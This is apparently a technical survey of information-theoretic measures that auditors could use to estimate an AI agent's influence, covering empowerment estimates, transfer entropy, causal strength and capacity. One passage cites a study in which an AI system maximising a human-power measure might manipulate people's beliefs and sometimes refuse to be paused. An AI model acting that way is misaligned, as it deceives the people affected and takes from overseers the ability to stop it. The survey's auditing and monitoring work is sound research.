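Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a test in which agents use software tools to help customers. In the airline tasks, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. In the retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, estimated empowerment fell as model size increased. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, each of which produced a different error message, and EELMA counted this variation as influence.

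Song and colleagues have a theorem linking effective empowerment to reward, but it assumes, among other things, that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states. This assumption matters in the retail tasks, for example, because no customer wants an error message.

#### The password test

EELMA may be more useful for finding when an agent gains influence. Song and colleagues modified the shop administration site so that agents had to find a username and password and log in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never succeeded. GPT-4o without memory also never did, but it had only 20 attempts.

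Typing a valid username or password had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 bits for invalid ones. Logging in earned no reward, so a measure based on task success would have missed it. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because there were only 22 invalid username entries. True empowerment can't be negative, so the −0.094 reflects estimation error, which is about a third as large as the effect. An auditor could still use EELMA to choose which moments in a long transcript to read first.

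#### What the estimates can't show

EELMA measures how well actions predict later states, so a common cause of both can raise its score even when the actions have no effect. Suppose an agent always starts by scrolling down when sent to buy shoes and up when sent to buy a hat, and that scrolling affects nothing later. The task determines both the scroll and the later product page, but EELMA does not take the task into account, so it would score the scroll as influence.

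EELMA estimates effective empowerment and not capacity, so it also gives little information about what an agent might do if it behaved differently. For example, having an administrator's password would not raise an agent's estimate if the agent never used it. The models in these experiments are also old, and most completed fewer than one in five of the website tasks. Current agents are far more capable, so the link between empowerment and success may be stronger or weaker for them.

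In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) warn that effective empowerment can be a very weak lower bound on the maximum. They present the first method for estimating the maximum from logged data alone. The method uses the logs to train a new policy with a fixed number of "skills", making the futures that each skill leads to as distinguishable as possible from those of the other skills. The new policy's effective empowerment is the estimate. The method was developed for simulated control tasks, not for language models. It also keeps the new policy close to the actions in the logs. For example, if nobody in the logs ever typed the password, the method would have no data on what happens after someone types it.

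### Influence without goals

Even a perfect estimate of empowerment would leave out whether an agent can get what it wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make this objection and propose an alternative. They want AI systems to preserve the power of the people they work with, without having to know what those people's goals are. For each goal g that a person might have, they define her capability C(g) as the probability that she would reach it if she pursued it, discounted for delay. They then combine these into a measure of individual power:

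I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

They derive this form from axioms. One is that reliable power is worth more than unreliable power, which requires ζ to be greater than 1, and they suggest 2. With that value, someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can reach any of four goals, each with a probability of one half, has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

If the goal in the cooling example is to keep the hall within 1 degree of its set point, the agent achieves it in 68% of hours. Without its load sensor, the best it could do is leave the cooling at its usual level, which would achieve the goal in 25% of hours. So the agent's capability for this goal is 0.68 even though its effective empowerment is 0.

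Unlike empowerment, this measure requires a list of goals and a model of how the person would behave if she had each one. It may also be unsafe to maximise. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) studies an AI system designed to increase a similar measure, and the possible effects it lists include manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused.

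#### A chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how the two measures are related. Suppose a person has one of N equally likely goals, and an observer watches what happens without knowing which one she has. Goal revelation is the number of bits that the observer learns about her goal. If no course of events can satisfy two goals at once, then

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

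where directed information is the information that her actions actually carry to later states, respecting time order. Each inequality has a fairly simple explanation:

- **Floor and revelation.** If she usually gets what she wants, the observer can guess her goal by looking at what she got. Fano's inequality, which relates the error rate of a guess to the remaining uncertainty, turns her success rate into a minimum number of bits. This minimum is the floor, and it rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power.
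- **Revelation and directed information.** Her goal affects the world only through her actions. What happens therefore can't reveal more about her goal than her actions carry to the world.
- **Directed information and empowerment.** Her behaviour is one of the ways of acting over which empowerment takes the maximum.

The chain doesn't work in the other direction, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give two counterexamples. In the first, a person has three steps, and her goal is to enter one of four rooms. An assistant can make either the doors work or seven switches that do nothing useful, but not both.

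If the doors work, she can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or never enter any. That gives 13 possible histories and an empowerment of log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. If the switches work, she can flip one of seven switches or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 histories and 9 bits, though she can't enter any room. An assistant that tried to maximise her empowerment would therefore lock the doors. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) similarly proves that an agent can have arbitrarily many bits of empowerment over an irrelevant variable while learning nothing about the one that matters.

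The other counterexample is an interface that gives people the wrong thing. Suppose a person has one button for tea and one for coffee. Each works 90% of the time and otherwise produces a failure that is the same for both buttons. The observer learns her goal completely 90% of the time and learns nothing the rest of the time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires, the button for tea produces coffee and vice versa. She now never gets what she wants, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out her goal just as often.

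| Interface | Goal attained | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors work | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
| Only the switches work | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Two buttons, wired correctly | 90% | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two buttons, wires swapped | 0% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

*The last four columns are in bits.*

Something similar could happen in the server hall. If the operators vary the set point with a variance of 4, and the hall's temperature equals the set point plus noise with a variance of 1, the temperature carries ½ log₂ (1 + 4/1) = 1.16 bits of information about the set point. Suppose a wiring fault reverses the operators' changes, so that asking for one degree warmer makes the hall one degree colder. The temperature still carries 1.16 bits, but the standard deviation of its error from the set point rises from 1 degree to 4.1.

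The operators would probably notice this and start asking for the opposite of what they wanted. Likewise, the person with two buttons could learn to press the other one, and would then succeed 90% of the time again. Her capability is 0 only until she learns about the swap. Empowerment counts options she hasn't discovered, while Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on how she would actually behave.

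Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The same situation scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Random picks would agree only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. However, every outcome in these environments was a possible goal and no wires were swapped, so the measures could agree much less in a real system with many irrelevant things to influence.

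## Reading influence from logs: transfer entropy and its relatives

An auditor who can't experiment on a deployed system may still have its logs, which record what the agent did, how the target variable changed, and when. The usual way to look for influence in them is to test whether adding the agent's past actions to the variable's own past improves predictions of the variable.

The economist Clive Granger turned this idea into a test in 1969. To test whether a heater affects a room's temperature, one fits two regressions. The first predicts the next hour's temperature from earlier temperatures, and the second also uses earlier heater settings. If adding the heater settings improves the prediction, the heater "Granger-causes" the temperature. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) measures the strength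 of this effect by the relative increase in the variance of the prediction error when the source, here the heater, is left out. If the variance grows from 1 to 4, the measure is (4 − 1)/1 = 3.

Transfer entropy makes the same comparison in bits. In 2000, Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defined it as the information that one series provides about another's next value beyond what the other's own past provides. With one step of history, as in *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), the formula is

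T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ)

Transfer entropy works for categories as well as numbers, and it can detect relationships that a linear regression would miss. For Gaussian variables it is equivalent to Granger causality, as *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves. The heater's score of 3 corresponds to a transfer entropy of ½ log₂ (1 + 3) = 1 bit.

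Schreiber introduced transfer entropy to separate information that two systems exchange from information they merely share. Two lamps that blink in time with each other have 1 bit of mutual information even if neither affects the other, but their transfer entropy is 0 because each lamp's own past already predicts it. Schreiber also compared the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. Time-delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath over a range of scales. Schreiber cautioned that both signals might be responding to an outside trigger.

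Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990, adds up the contributions over a whole sequence of n steps:

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

Directed information also includes whatever X and Y share within the same time step. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, describe it as the sum of the transfer entropies and this instantaneous part. The difference matters for logs because an hourly record may put an action and its effect in the same row.

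*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measure depends on direction, using an example where X is a series of n fair coin flips and Y always shows the next flip in advance. The directed information from X to Y is 0, while the past of Y provides n − 1 bits about X. However, Y could also be a list of perfect forecasts. Weather forecasts that are always right carry a great deal of directed information to the weather without affecting it.

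### Getting a number from a log

Estimating transfer entropy takes four steps:

1. Choose the time step and the lags, meaning how many past values of each series to use. With too few lags for the target, some of its own momentum may look like influence from the source. With too many, the data run out. Two on/off series with one lag each have 8 possible combinations of past and next values, but with five lags each they have 2,048.
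2. Choose what else to condition on. If the logs contain a third variable that might drive both series, both predictions should include its past.
3. Estimate the probabilities. Counting is enough for a few categories. For continuous measurements, one can sort the values into bins, count neighbouring points as Schreiber did, or fit regressions. For directed information, Zhao, Permuter and colleagues, in *Universal Estimation of Directed Information*, adapt a data compression method, and Tsur and colleagues also survey estimators that use neural networks.
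4. Compare the result with shuffled data. Shuffling the source's values in time breaks any link with the target. If the real estimate is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, it may be due to chance.

The last step is necessary because estimates from a finite log are nearly always above zero. For two unrelated series with four levels each, the estimate would average about 0.03 bits over 1,000 hours. Shuffling also destroys the source's own pattern over time, so shifting the whole series by a random amount can give a fairer comparison.

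Estimating transfer entropy can also require a lot of data. Cattafesta and colleagues used 10 million time steps, binning, and a correction from shuffled data to estimate it for a system of only two variables. Their estimates still disagreed with theory when the target changed very slowly or flipped sign at almost every step.

### Two series that copy each other

Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each sets today's price to whatever the other charged yesterday. Both start high or both start low, with equal probability. Each shop determines the other's next price, but the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions. A shop's own past price predicts its next one perfectly, so the other shop's price adds no information.

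In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) discuss a system of this kind, which they credit to Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani. They argue that the influence in each direction should be 1 bit. Their own measure, causal strength, gives 1 bit because it is based on cutting the causal arrow between the two series. They concede that the example is somewhat unfair to transfer entropy. Observation alone could not distinguish these shops from two that ignore each other and never change their prices.

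They therefore add occasional copying errors, which make the two cases distinguishable. If each copy goes wrong with probability ε, then

transfer entropy = h(2ε(1 − ε)) − h(ε)

causal strength = 1 − h(ε)

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. These formulas give:

| Copying errors | Transfer entropy (bits) | Causal strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.19 |
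| 10% | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

As copying becomes more reliable, causal strength rises towards 1 bit while transfer entropy eventually falls to 0. With 1% errors, a shop's price differs from its own price two days earlier only 1.98% of the time, so its own past predicts its price almost as well as the other shop's price does. An auditor who used transfer entropy to find pricing algorithms that copy each other might therefore miss those that copy most reliably. Janzing and colleagues say directed information has the same problem because it also conditions on the target's past.

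### Causes that work only together

Suppose a button toggles a lamp, and every minute someone tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button. The lamp's new state is the exclusive-or of the press and its old state, so the lamp is on if either the button was pressed or the lamp was already on, but not both.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, analyse a pair of series that behave like a button and a lamp it toggles. The transfer entropy from the button to the lamp is 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty about the lamp's next state. But knowing only whether the button was pressed, or only the lamp's old state, doesn't help predict the next state at all. James and colleagues therefore object to attributing the bit to the button alone, because it depends on both the press and the old state.

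This objection matters less if an auditor only wants to know whether pressing the button changes the lamp. It does so every time, so 1 bit is a reasonable answer. But 1 bit is misleading as the press's share of the outcome, because the same calculation also gives 1 bit to the lamp's old state once the press is known.

In their other example, two series jointly determine a third. A lamp on a staircase with a switch at each end behaves this way if it is on whenever the switches are in different positions. Suppose two people each set one switch by coin toss every minute. The transfer entropy from either switch to the lamp is 0, although moving either one always changes the lamp. If the auditor also conditions on the other switch, the transfer entropy from each switch is 1 bit. The two values add up to 2 bits, although the lamp has only 1 bit of entropy.

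Partial information decomposition explains these results by dividing what two sources reveal about a target into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either source, like the reading on two thermometers side by side. Each source may also have unique information (U₁ and U₂) that the other lacks. Synergistic information (S) is available only from both together, as with the staircase switches. The parts combine as follows:

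I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₁;Y | X₂) = U₁ + S

Conditioning on X₂ therefore removes redundant information and adds synergistic information. In transfer entropy, X₂ is the target's own past. Transfer entropy leaves out the 1 bit of redundant information in the two shops and includes the 1 bit of synergistic information in the button and the lamp's old state. James and colleagues suggest that only the unique part should count as information flow, but note that there was no broadly accepted way to measure it.

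How much this matters in practice depends on how often causes combine in this way. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) checked transfer entropy against circuits whose wiring they knew, beginning with single logic gates. An AND gate with two random inputs has an output entropy of 0.81 bits. The transfer entropy from each input is 0.31 bits, so together they leave 0.19 bits unaccounted for.

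They then used simulated evolution to produce small networks of artificial neurons that could detect motion or locate sounds, and treated any transfer entropy above zero as a sign of a causal link:

| | Motion detection | Sound location |
|---|---|---|
| Real links found | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Unlinked pairs wrongly flagged | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Correct detections per network | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False alarms per network | 15.2 | 34.4 |

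False alarms outnumbered correct detections because most pairs of neurons had no link. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more real links. Conditions were nearly ideal, with no noise, complete recordings and every possible sensory input. An auditor working from the logs of a deployed AI system should expect to do worse.

### Perfect control leaves no trace

In the cooling example, the agent cancels the heat load and leaves only noise in Y, so the cooling has no correlation and no mutual information with Y.

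Because the cooling acts within the hour, the cooling decision has to count as part of the past when we calculate transfer entropy. Suppose, then, that the log records the decision at the start of each hour and the temperature at the end. Earlier temperatures don't help to predict the next one, so transfer entropy equals mutual information here and is also 0.

Worse control would produce a higher value. If the agent's rule is A = gD, then Y = (1 − g)D + N, and the results for different values of g are:

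| Cooling rule | Variance of Y | Correlation of A and Y | Transfer entropy from A to Y (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 10 | Undefined | 0 |
| A = 0.1D | 8.29 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| A = 0.5D | 3.25 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| A = D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1.5D | 3.25 | −0.83 | 0.85 |

An agent that offsets only a tenth of the heat load has the highest transfer entropy in the table. Its cooling has very little effect, but it reveals the heat load, which largely determines the temperature. The positive correlation might suggest that cooling warms the hall. The perfect controller has the same transfer entropy as one that does nothing.

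Many methods for inferring causes from observational data assume faithfulness, which means that variables are uncorrelated only when the causal graph requires it. The usual justification is that two causal effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly by coincidence. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that this justification fails for control systems, because they work by cancelling disturbances.

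Kennaway simulated a controller that senses only the variable it controls. The controller's output and that variable directly affect each other, but their correlation was 0.002. The disturbance also directly affects the variable, but their correlation was 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero. The output's correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, although neither directly affects the other.

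Longer runs and different settings don't remove this pattern. Incomplete measurements can also hide an otherwise obvious relationship. In Kennaway's simulation, the controlled variable is exactly the sum of the output and the disturbance. When a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unmeasured, the correlation between the controlled variable and the measured part of the sum dropped from 1 to 0.13.

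More frequent readings sometimes help. Kennaway describes a capacitor, in which the current depends on how fast the voltage changes. Widely spaced readings of voltage and current look unrelated, but closely spaced ones trace visible paths. For control systems, Kennaway's main remedy is to disturb the variable and see whether something compensates.

### Hidden common causes

Suppose the cooling in the server hall is fixed at its usual level, and a screen on the wall shows the heat load. The screen has no effect on the temperature, but the transfer entropy from screen to temperature is ½ log₂ (1 + 9/1) = 1.66 bits. This happens to equal the cooling agent's empowerment. The result would also pass a shuffle test, because the screen does help predict the temperature.

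If the auditor has a record of the heat load, she can condition on it. The screen's transfer entropy then drops to 0, which is correct. But the cooling agent's transfer entropy is still 0, because its cooling is completely predictable from the load.

A less precise agent would be easier to study, because its errors act as small unplanned experiments. Suppose the cooling unit makes random errors with a variance of 1, so that A = D + e and Y = N − e. The transfer entropy from cooling to temperature is then only 0.04 bits, but it rises to 0.5 bits after conditioning on the heat load.

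Conditioning can also separate direct from indirect influence. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) proposes a version of transfer entropy that conditions on other series. If X affects Y only through Z, X adds nothing to the prediction of Y once Z is known. In branching networks, where one series can drive several others, *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) finds that transfer entropy without suitable conditioning infers many links that don't exist.

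But conditioning can also make a real influence look weaker. Cattafesta and colleagues compare Granger causality with the target's direct response to a typical fluctuation in the source, relative to the noise. In a linear system with one source and one target, they show that

Granger measure = direct response × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between source and target. With a correlation of 0.8, the Granger measure is 64% lower than the direct response. Conditioning on more variables can only widen the gap. In brain scans covering 80 regions in 10 people, the measure was 39.4% below the response when they conditioned on the target region alone, and 73.0% below when they conditioned on all the other regions too.

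An auditor therefore can't solve the problem by conditioning on everything in the log. She has to decide which variables are plausible common causes, and unrecorded ones remain a risk.

### Prediction and causal effect

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, defend transfer entropy by distinguishing two quantities that people often confuse. Predictive transfer is how much knowing the source helps predict the target's next state, while causal effect is how much changing the source would change that state. They measure predictive transfer with transfer entropy and causal effect with information flow, which is mutual information computed after setting the cause by intervention.

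They illustrate the difference with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they studied, most of the row settles into a repeating background, and patterns called gliders move across it.

In the background of a cellular automaton, a cell's own history almost completely predicts its next state, so transfer entropy from a neighbour is close to 0. The neighbour still has a strong causal effect, because changing it would change the cell. Transfer entropy is high where a glider arrives, since the neighbour's state then adds information that the cell's own history doesn't contain. Information flow, which measures causal effect, is about as high there as in the background, because the same rule operates everywhere. Transfer entropy is therefore better for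 finding gliders, while information flow is better for finding which cells affect which.

The amount of history an auditor includes can change which question transfer entropy answers. For influence from one cell to its neighbour on the right, Lizier and Prokopenko report these averages:

| Measure | Average (bits) |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, 16 steps of history | 0.080 |
| The same, also conditioned on the other neighbour | 0.193 |
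| Conditioned transfer entropy, 1 step of history | 0.521 |
| Information flow | 0.523 |

Transfer entropy almost matches information flow when it uses one step of history and includes the other neighbour. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend this form as the next best guide to causal effect when intervention is impossible and the logs don't allow a proper causal adjustment. It requires conditioning on the target's actual causes and, within the target's own past, only on the parts that directly affect its next state.

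The logs must also contain the right combinations of events. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only when flammable material is nearby. If the logs never include a short circuit near flammable material without another possible cause of fire, transfer entropy can't reveal the link. The cooling agent's logs have a similar gap, since the cooling never departs from the heat load.

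Lizier and Prokopenko's distinction is a good defence of transfer entropy as a measure of prediction, but it also makes the name unfortunate. They found positive transfer entropy between cells too far apart for one to affect the other in the time available. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) uses the more accurate phrase "directed predictive contribution".

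### Interpreting a reading

A positive value that passes the shuffle test shows that the agent's actions help predict the target variable. This may be useful for monitoring even if the actions have no effect on the variable. To conclude that the actions change it, an auditor needs a reason to rule out common causes. The best reason is that the agent chose some actions at random, as when a website randomly decides which visitors see a new layout.

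A value of zero is weak evidence that an agent has no influence. The evidence is stronger if the agent's actions varied independently of the variable's other causes, the auditor has checked for combined effects, and nothing was regulating the variable. The log must also be long enough to detect an effect of the size that matters. An agent that always responds to its surroundings in the same way will usually fail the first condition.

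A change in transfer entropy reflects a change in the system, but not necessarily in the agent. Suppose the cooling agent offsets half the heat load, and the operators fit better doors that cut the standard deviation of the noise from 1 degree to 0.5. The transfer entropy rises from 0.85 to 1.66 bits, although the agent's behavior is unchanged. If the agent had been offsetting the whole load, a rise from zero would suggest that its control was getting worse, and the sign of the correlation would show whether it was cooling too little or too much. An alarm triggered by rising transfer entropy could therefore catch a failing controller, but it might also go off when the noise falls.

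## Measuring influence by intervening

An auditor can't tell from the server hall's logs whether the cooling affects the temperature, because the cooling always follows the heat load. If she is allowed to set the cooling herself, she can find out in an afternoon. She still has to choose how to vary it and how to summarise the results, and the measured influence for the same hall ranges from 0 to 1.66 bits depending on those choices.

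### The average causal effect

The simplest summary compares averages. For a cause that is either on (1) or off (0), the average causal effect is

E(Y | do(A=1)) − E(Y | do(A=0))

where E stands for the average. If Y is also either on or off, this is a difference between two probabilities. For example, Mr Jones's sprinkler has an average causal effect of 25 percentage points on whether his grass is green. In the server hall, do(A=a) leaves Y = D − a + N, which averages −a, so each extra degree of cooling lowers the temperature by one degree.

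The result is in the units of Y, which makes it easy to explain. But as Janzing and colleagues point out, it reflects only changes in the average. Suppose the auditor switches the agent's whole control rule on and off, with the cooling at its usual level when the rule is off. The temperature deviation averages 0 either way, so the rule's average causal effect on Y is 0 degrees, even though the rule cuts the variance from 10 to 1. She would detect the effect if she used the squared deviation as the outcome.

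### Information flow

Information flow registers any change in the distribution of the effect. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare it to tracing water in a river. A hydrologist adds a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and looks for it downstream. Similarly, someone can set a variable to values that have nothing to do with the rest of the system. Any information about those values that turns up elsewhere must have come from that variable. The formula is

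I(A→Y) = Σ p(a) Σ p(y | do(a)) log₂ [p(y | do(a)) / p*(y)]

where p*(y) is the average of p(y | do(a)) over the usual distribution of A. This is the mutual information between A and Y in an experiment where someone draws A at random, with its usual frequencies but without looking at its usual causes.

In the server hall, the auditor would draw the cooling at random with a variance of 9. The calculation is then the same as for empowerment with an unknown load:

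I(A→Y) = ½ log₂ (1 + 9/10) = 0.46 bits

Ay and Polani also define a version of information flow in which someone sets other variables at the same time. If the auditor sets the heat load too, the agent still reads it and sets A = D. Each load then occurs with only one level of cooling, so the information flow is 0.

### Cutting the arrow

Janzing and colleagues intervene on an arrow in the causal graph instead of on a variable. They treat the arrow as a wire. Someone cuts it and feeds the loose end with random values that have the same distribution as the original signal. Causal strength is the relative entropy between the behaviour of the intact system, P, and that of the cut system, P_cut:

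C(A→Y) = Σ P log₂ (P / P_cut)

This is the average number of extra bits needed to record what the intact system does using a code designed for the cut system.

Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who request it more often than others do. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving the same number of doses to randomly chosen people, regardless of their age or whether they requested it. Causal strength measures how much the pattern of infections would then change.

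In the server hall, cutting the arrow means giving the hall the cooling that the agent chose in some other, randomly selected hour. The calculation has four steps:

1. In the intact system, when the load is d, the cooling is also d. The temperature deviation then has mean 0 and variance 1.
2. In the cut system, the cooling has nothing to do with the load. When the load is d, the temperature deviation has mean d and variance 9 + 1 = 10.
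3. The relative entropy between these two Gaussian distributions is ½ log₂ 10 + ½ [(1 + d²)/10 − 1] / ln 2.
4. The average of d² is 9, so the second term averages to zero. The causal strength is ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits.

Information flow is lower because it treats the heat load as noise, while causal strength takes the load as known.

| Measure | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect of cooling | Adds one degree of cooling | −1 degree |
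| Average causal effect of the controller | Switches the control rule on | 0 degrees |
| Information flow | Draws the cooling at random | 0.46 bits |
| Information flow with the load set | Sets the load and lets the agent respond | 0 bits |
| Causal strength | Replays cooling from another hour | 1.66 bits |

An agent that ignored the load and chose its cooling at random, with a variance of 9, would also score 0.46 and 1.66 bits. Both figures depend on how much the cooling varies and how it affects the hall, but not on whether the cooling varies at the right times. They are therefore the same for a controller that keeps the standard deviation at 1 degree and one that raises it to 4.4.

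### Five postulates and the measures they exclude

Janzing and colleagues defend their measure with five postulates about the strength of causal arrows:

- **Removal.** If a set of arrows has zero strength, the causal graph must still be consistent with the data after someone deletes them.
- **Mutual information.** If A is the only cause of Y and nothing else connects them, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information between A and Y.
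- **Locality.** The strength of an arrow into Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how often each combination of those causes occurs. It doesn't matter what produces the combinations.
- **Minimum.** An arrow is at least as strong as the mutual information between its two ends once the other direct causes of Y are known.
- **Subsets.** If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

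They then give a counterexample to each rival measure. The average causal effect fails the removal postulate for the staircase lamp with two randomly set switches, because the lamp is on half the time whichever way one switch is set. Mutual information can be positive even when no arrow connects the two variables, as with the screen that displays the heat load.

Mutual information conditioned on the other causes fails to measure influence correctly when one cause copies another. It is 0 for the cooling because knowing the load is enough to know how much the agent cooled. It would still be 0 if the load gradually stopped affecting the temperature directly, even though the cooling would then be the only direct cause. Transfer entropy has a similar problem with the two shops that copy each other's prices.

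Information flow has the same problem with the staircase lamp as the average causal effect if the auditor doesn't set the load, and it breaks locality if the auditor does. With the load set, it is 0 when the cooling copies the load but would be 1.66 bits if the load copied the cooling, even though the logs and the hall's response to load and cooling would be the same in both cases.

An earlier method of cutting arrows is the closest to that of Janzing and colleagues. It gives the same result for a single arrow, but when someone cuts several, it feeds the loose ends values that still match each other. If someone cuts the arrows from load and cooling to temperature and feeds in a matching load and cooling from another hour, their effects still cancel. The pair would then have zero strength although each arrow has a strength of 1.66 bits, which breaks the subsets postulate. Janzing and colleagues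 avoid this by feeding each loose end independently.

These arguments depend on the postulates, and the locality postulate in particular is open to dispute. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent adds anything to the heat load might reasonably care which of the two copies the other. Janzing and colleagues concede that their list of postulates may be incomplete, that a measure can violate it and still be appropriate, and that the right measure may depend on the purpose. They also assume that no hidden variable influences more than one of the variables in the graph.

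The combined strength of several arrows can differ from the sum of their individual strengths. Suppose a controller follows the majority of three sensors that always agree. Cutting any one sensor's arrow changes nothing, so each has zero strength, but cutting all three changes the controller's behaviour. By contrast, a variable that sends one bit to ten recipients exerts ten bits of influence in total.

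In the server hall, the arrows from load and cooling each have a strength of 1.66 bits, but their combined strength is only 1.44 bits. After one cut, the remaining cause pushes the expected temperature away from the set point. After both cuts, the expected temperature is back at the set point, though the variance is 19. So causal strength can show that an arrow matters, but it can't divide the outcome between the agent and the environment.

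### Actual and potential influence

In *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016) imagine a city with very few smokers where smoking always causes lung cancer. The actual influence of smoking on cancer there is small, but its potential influence is very high. If one resident in a thousand smoked and nobody else got lung cancer, the mutual information would be about 0.01 bits and the capacity would be 1 bit.

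Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information because capacity depends on what happens at values of the cause that are rare or absent in the data, which makes it hard to estimate. Gao and colleagues work with gene data, where a state that is rare in one sample can be common under other biological conditions. They therefore want a measure that doesn't depend on how often each value occurs, and they propose five axioms for it:

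- The measure is zero only if the cause makes no difference.
- A chain of causes is no stronger than any of its links.
- The strengths of two separate channels add up.
- A cause is at least as strong as another if it can produce every distribution of outcomes that the other can.
- The maximum goes to causes that can bring about every outcome for certain.

Capacity satisfies all five, but the shortcut of treating every value of the cause as equally likely does not. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 99 actions that lead to one state and one that leads to another. If all 100 actions are equally likely, the agent's choice sends only about 0.08 bits to the final state. But a lever that chooses between the unusual action and one particular ordinary one sends 1 bit. The chain from lever to action to state then appears stronger than its last link, from action to state.

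Gao and colleagues keep the capacity of a continuous cause finite by capping its mean square at the value in the data. In the server hall that cap is again 9, so capacity and information flow are both 0.46 bits. If the cooling unit could vary more than it usually does, with a variance of 36, its capacity would be ½ log₂ (1 + 36/10), or 1.10 bits, while the information flow would still be 0.46 bits.

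The objection about data still applies. Gao and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true capacity only if the values that matter for it are common enough in the sample. For an AI agent, the rare action may be the one that worries the auditor, so potential influence is the relevant quantity for safety. The auditor will usually have to produce that action in a test instead of waiting for it to appear in the logs.

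#### The effect of one particular action

Mutual information can be very small even when a particular value of the cause has a very large effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2020), Schamberg, Xie and colleagues use the example of a lottery. Winning it greatly raises a person's spending, so its average causal effect is large. But hardly anyone wins, so the mutual information between the lottery and spending is close to 0. The average causal effect measures how much winning changes spending, however rare a win is, while mutual information also depends on the chance of winning.

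They therefore define the effect of a single value a as the relative entropy between the distribution of outcomes under do(A=a) and the distribution when someone sets A at random with its usual frequencies. In the server hall, this effect is 0.12 bits for cooling at its usual level and 1.49 bits for 6 degrees of extra cooling. The average over all levels of cooling is the information flow, 0.46 bits. An auditor can report both the average and the actions that contribute most to it, although the estimates for rare actions need a lot of data.

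Schamberg and colleagues also object that neither information flow nor causal strength properly separates direct from indirect effects. For example, a contraceptive pill may raise the risk of blood clots directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also raises that risk. If the two effects cancel, the pill has no total effect on clots. The subsets postulate still gives the whole set of arrows a positive strength, because the individual arrows have one. Information flow can hold pregnancy fixed, but it can't let pregnancy take the value it would have had without the pill.

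Their alternative measures the direct effect by giving pregnancy the values it would have with the pill and changing only the pill's own action on clotting. It measures the indirect effect by changing only pregnancy. Both effects can be large while the total effect is zero, because relative entropy is never negative and so can't show that one effect offsets the other. An auditor who needs to know the direction of an effect should also report the change in the outcome's own units.

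### Performative power

Outside a laboratory, few people can set an AI system's actions at will, and regulators rarely know enough about a market to draw its causal graph. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that needs no such graph. It is the largest average change that a firm could cause in a population by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

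Here z(u) is what participant u does now, z_f(u) is what u would do if the firm took action f, and "dist" measures the distance between them. The investigator chooses the participants, the actions and the outcome. For a video platform, she could measure how much time viewers spend on radical content, or how much creators change their videos to suit the ranking.

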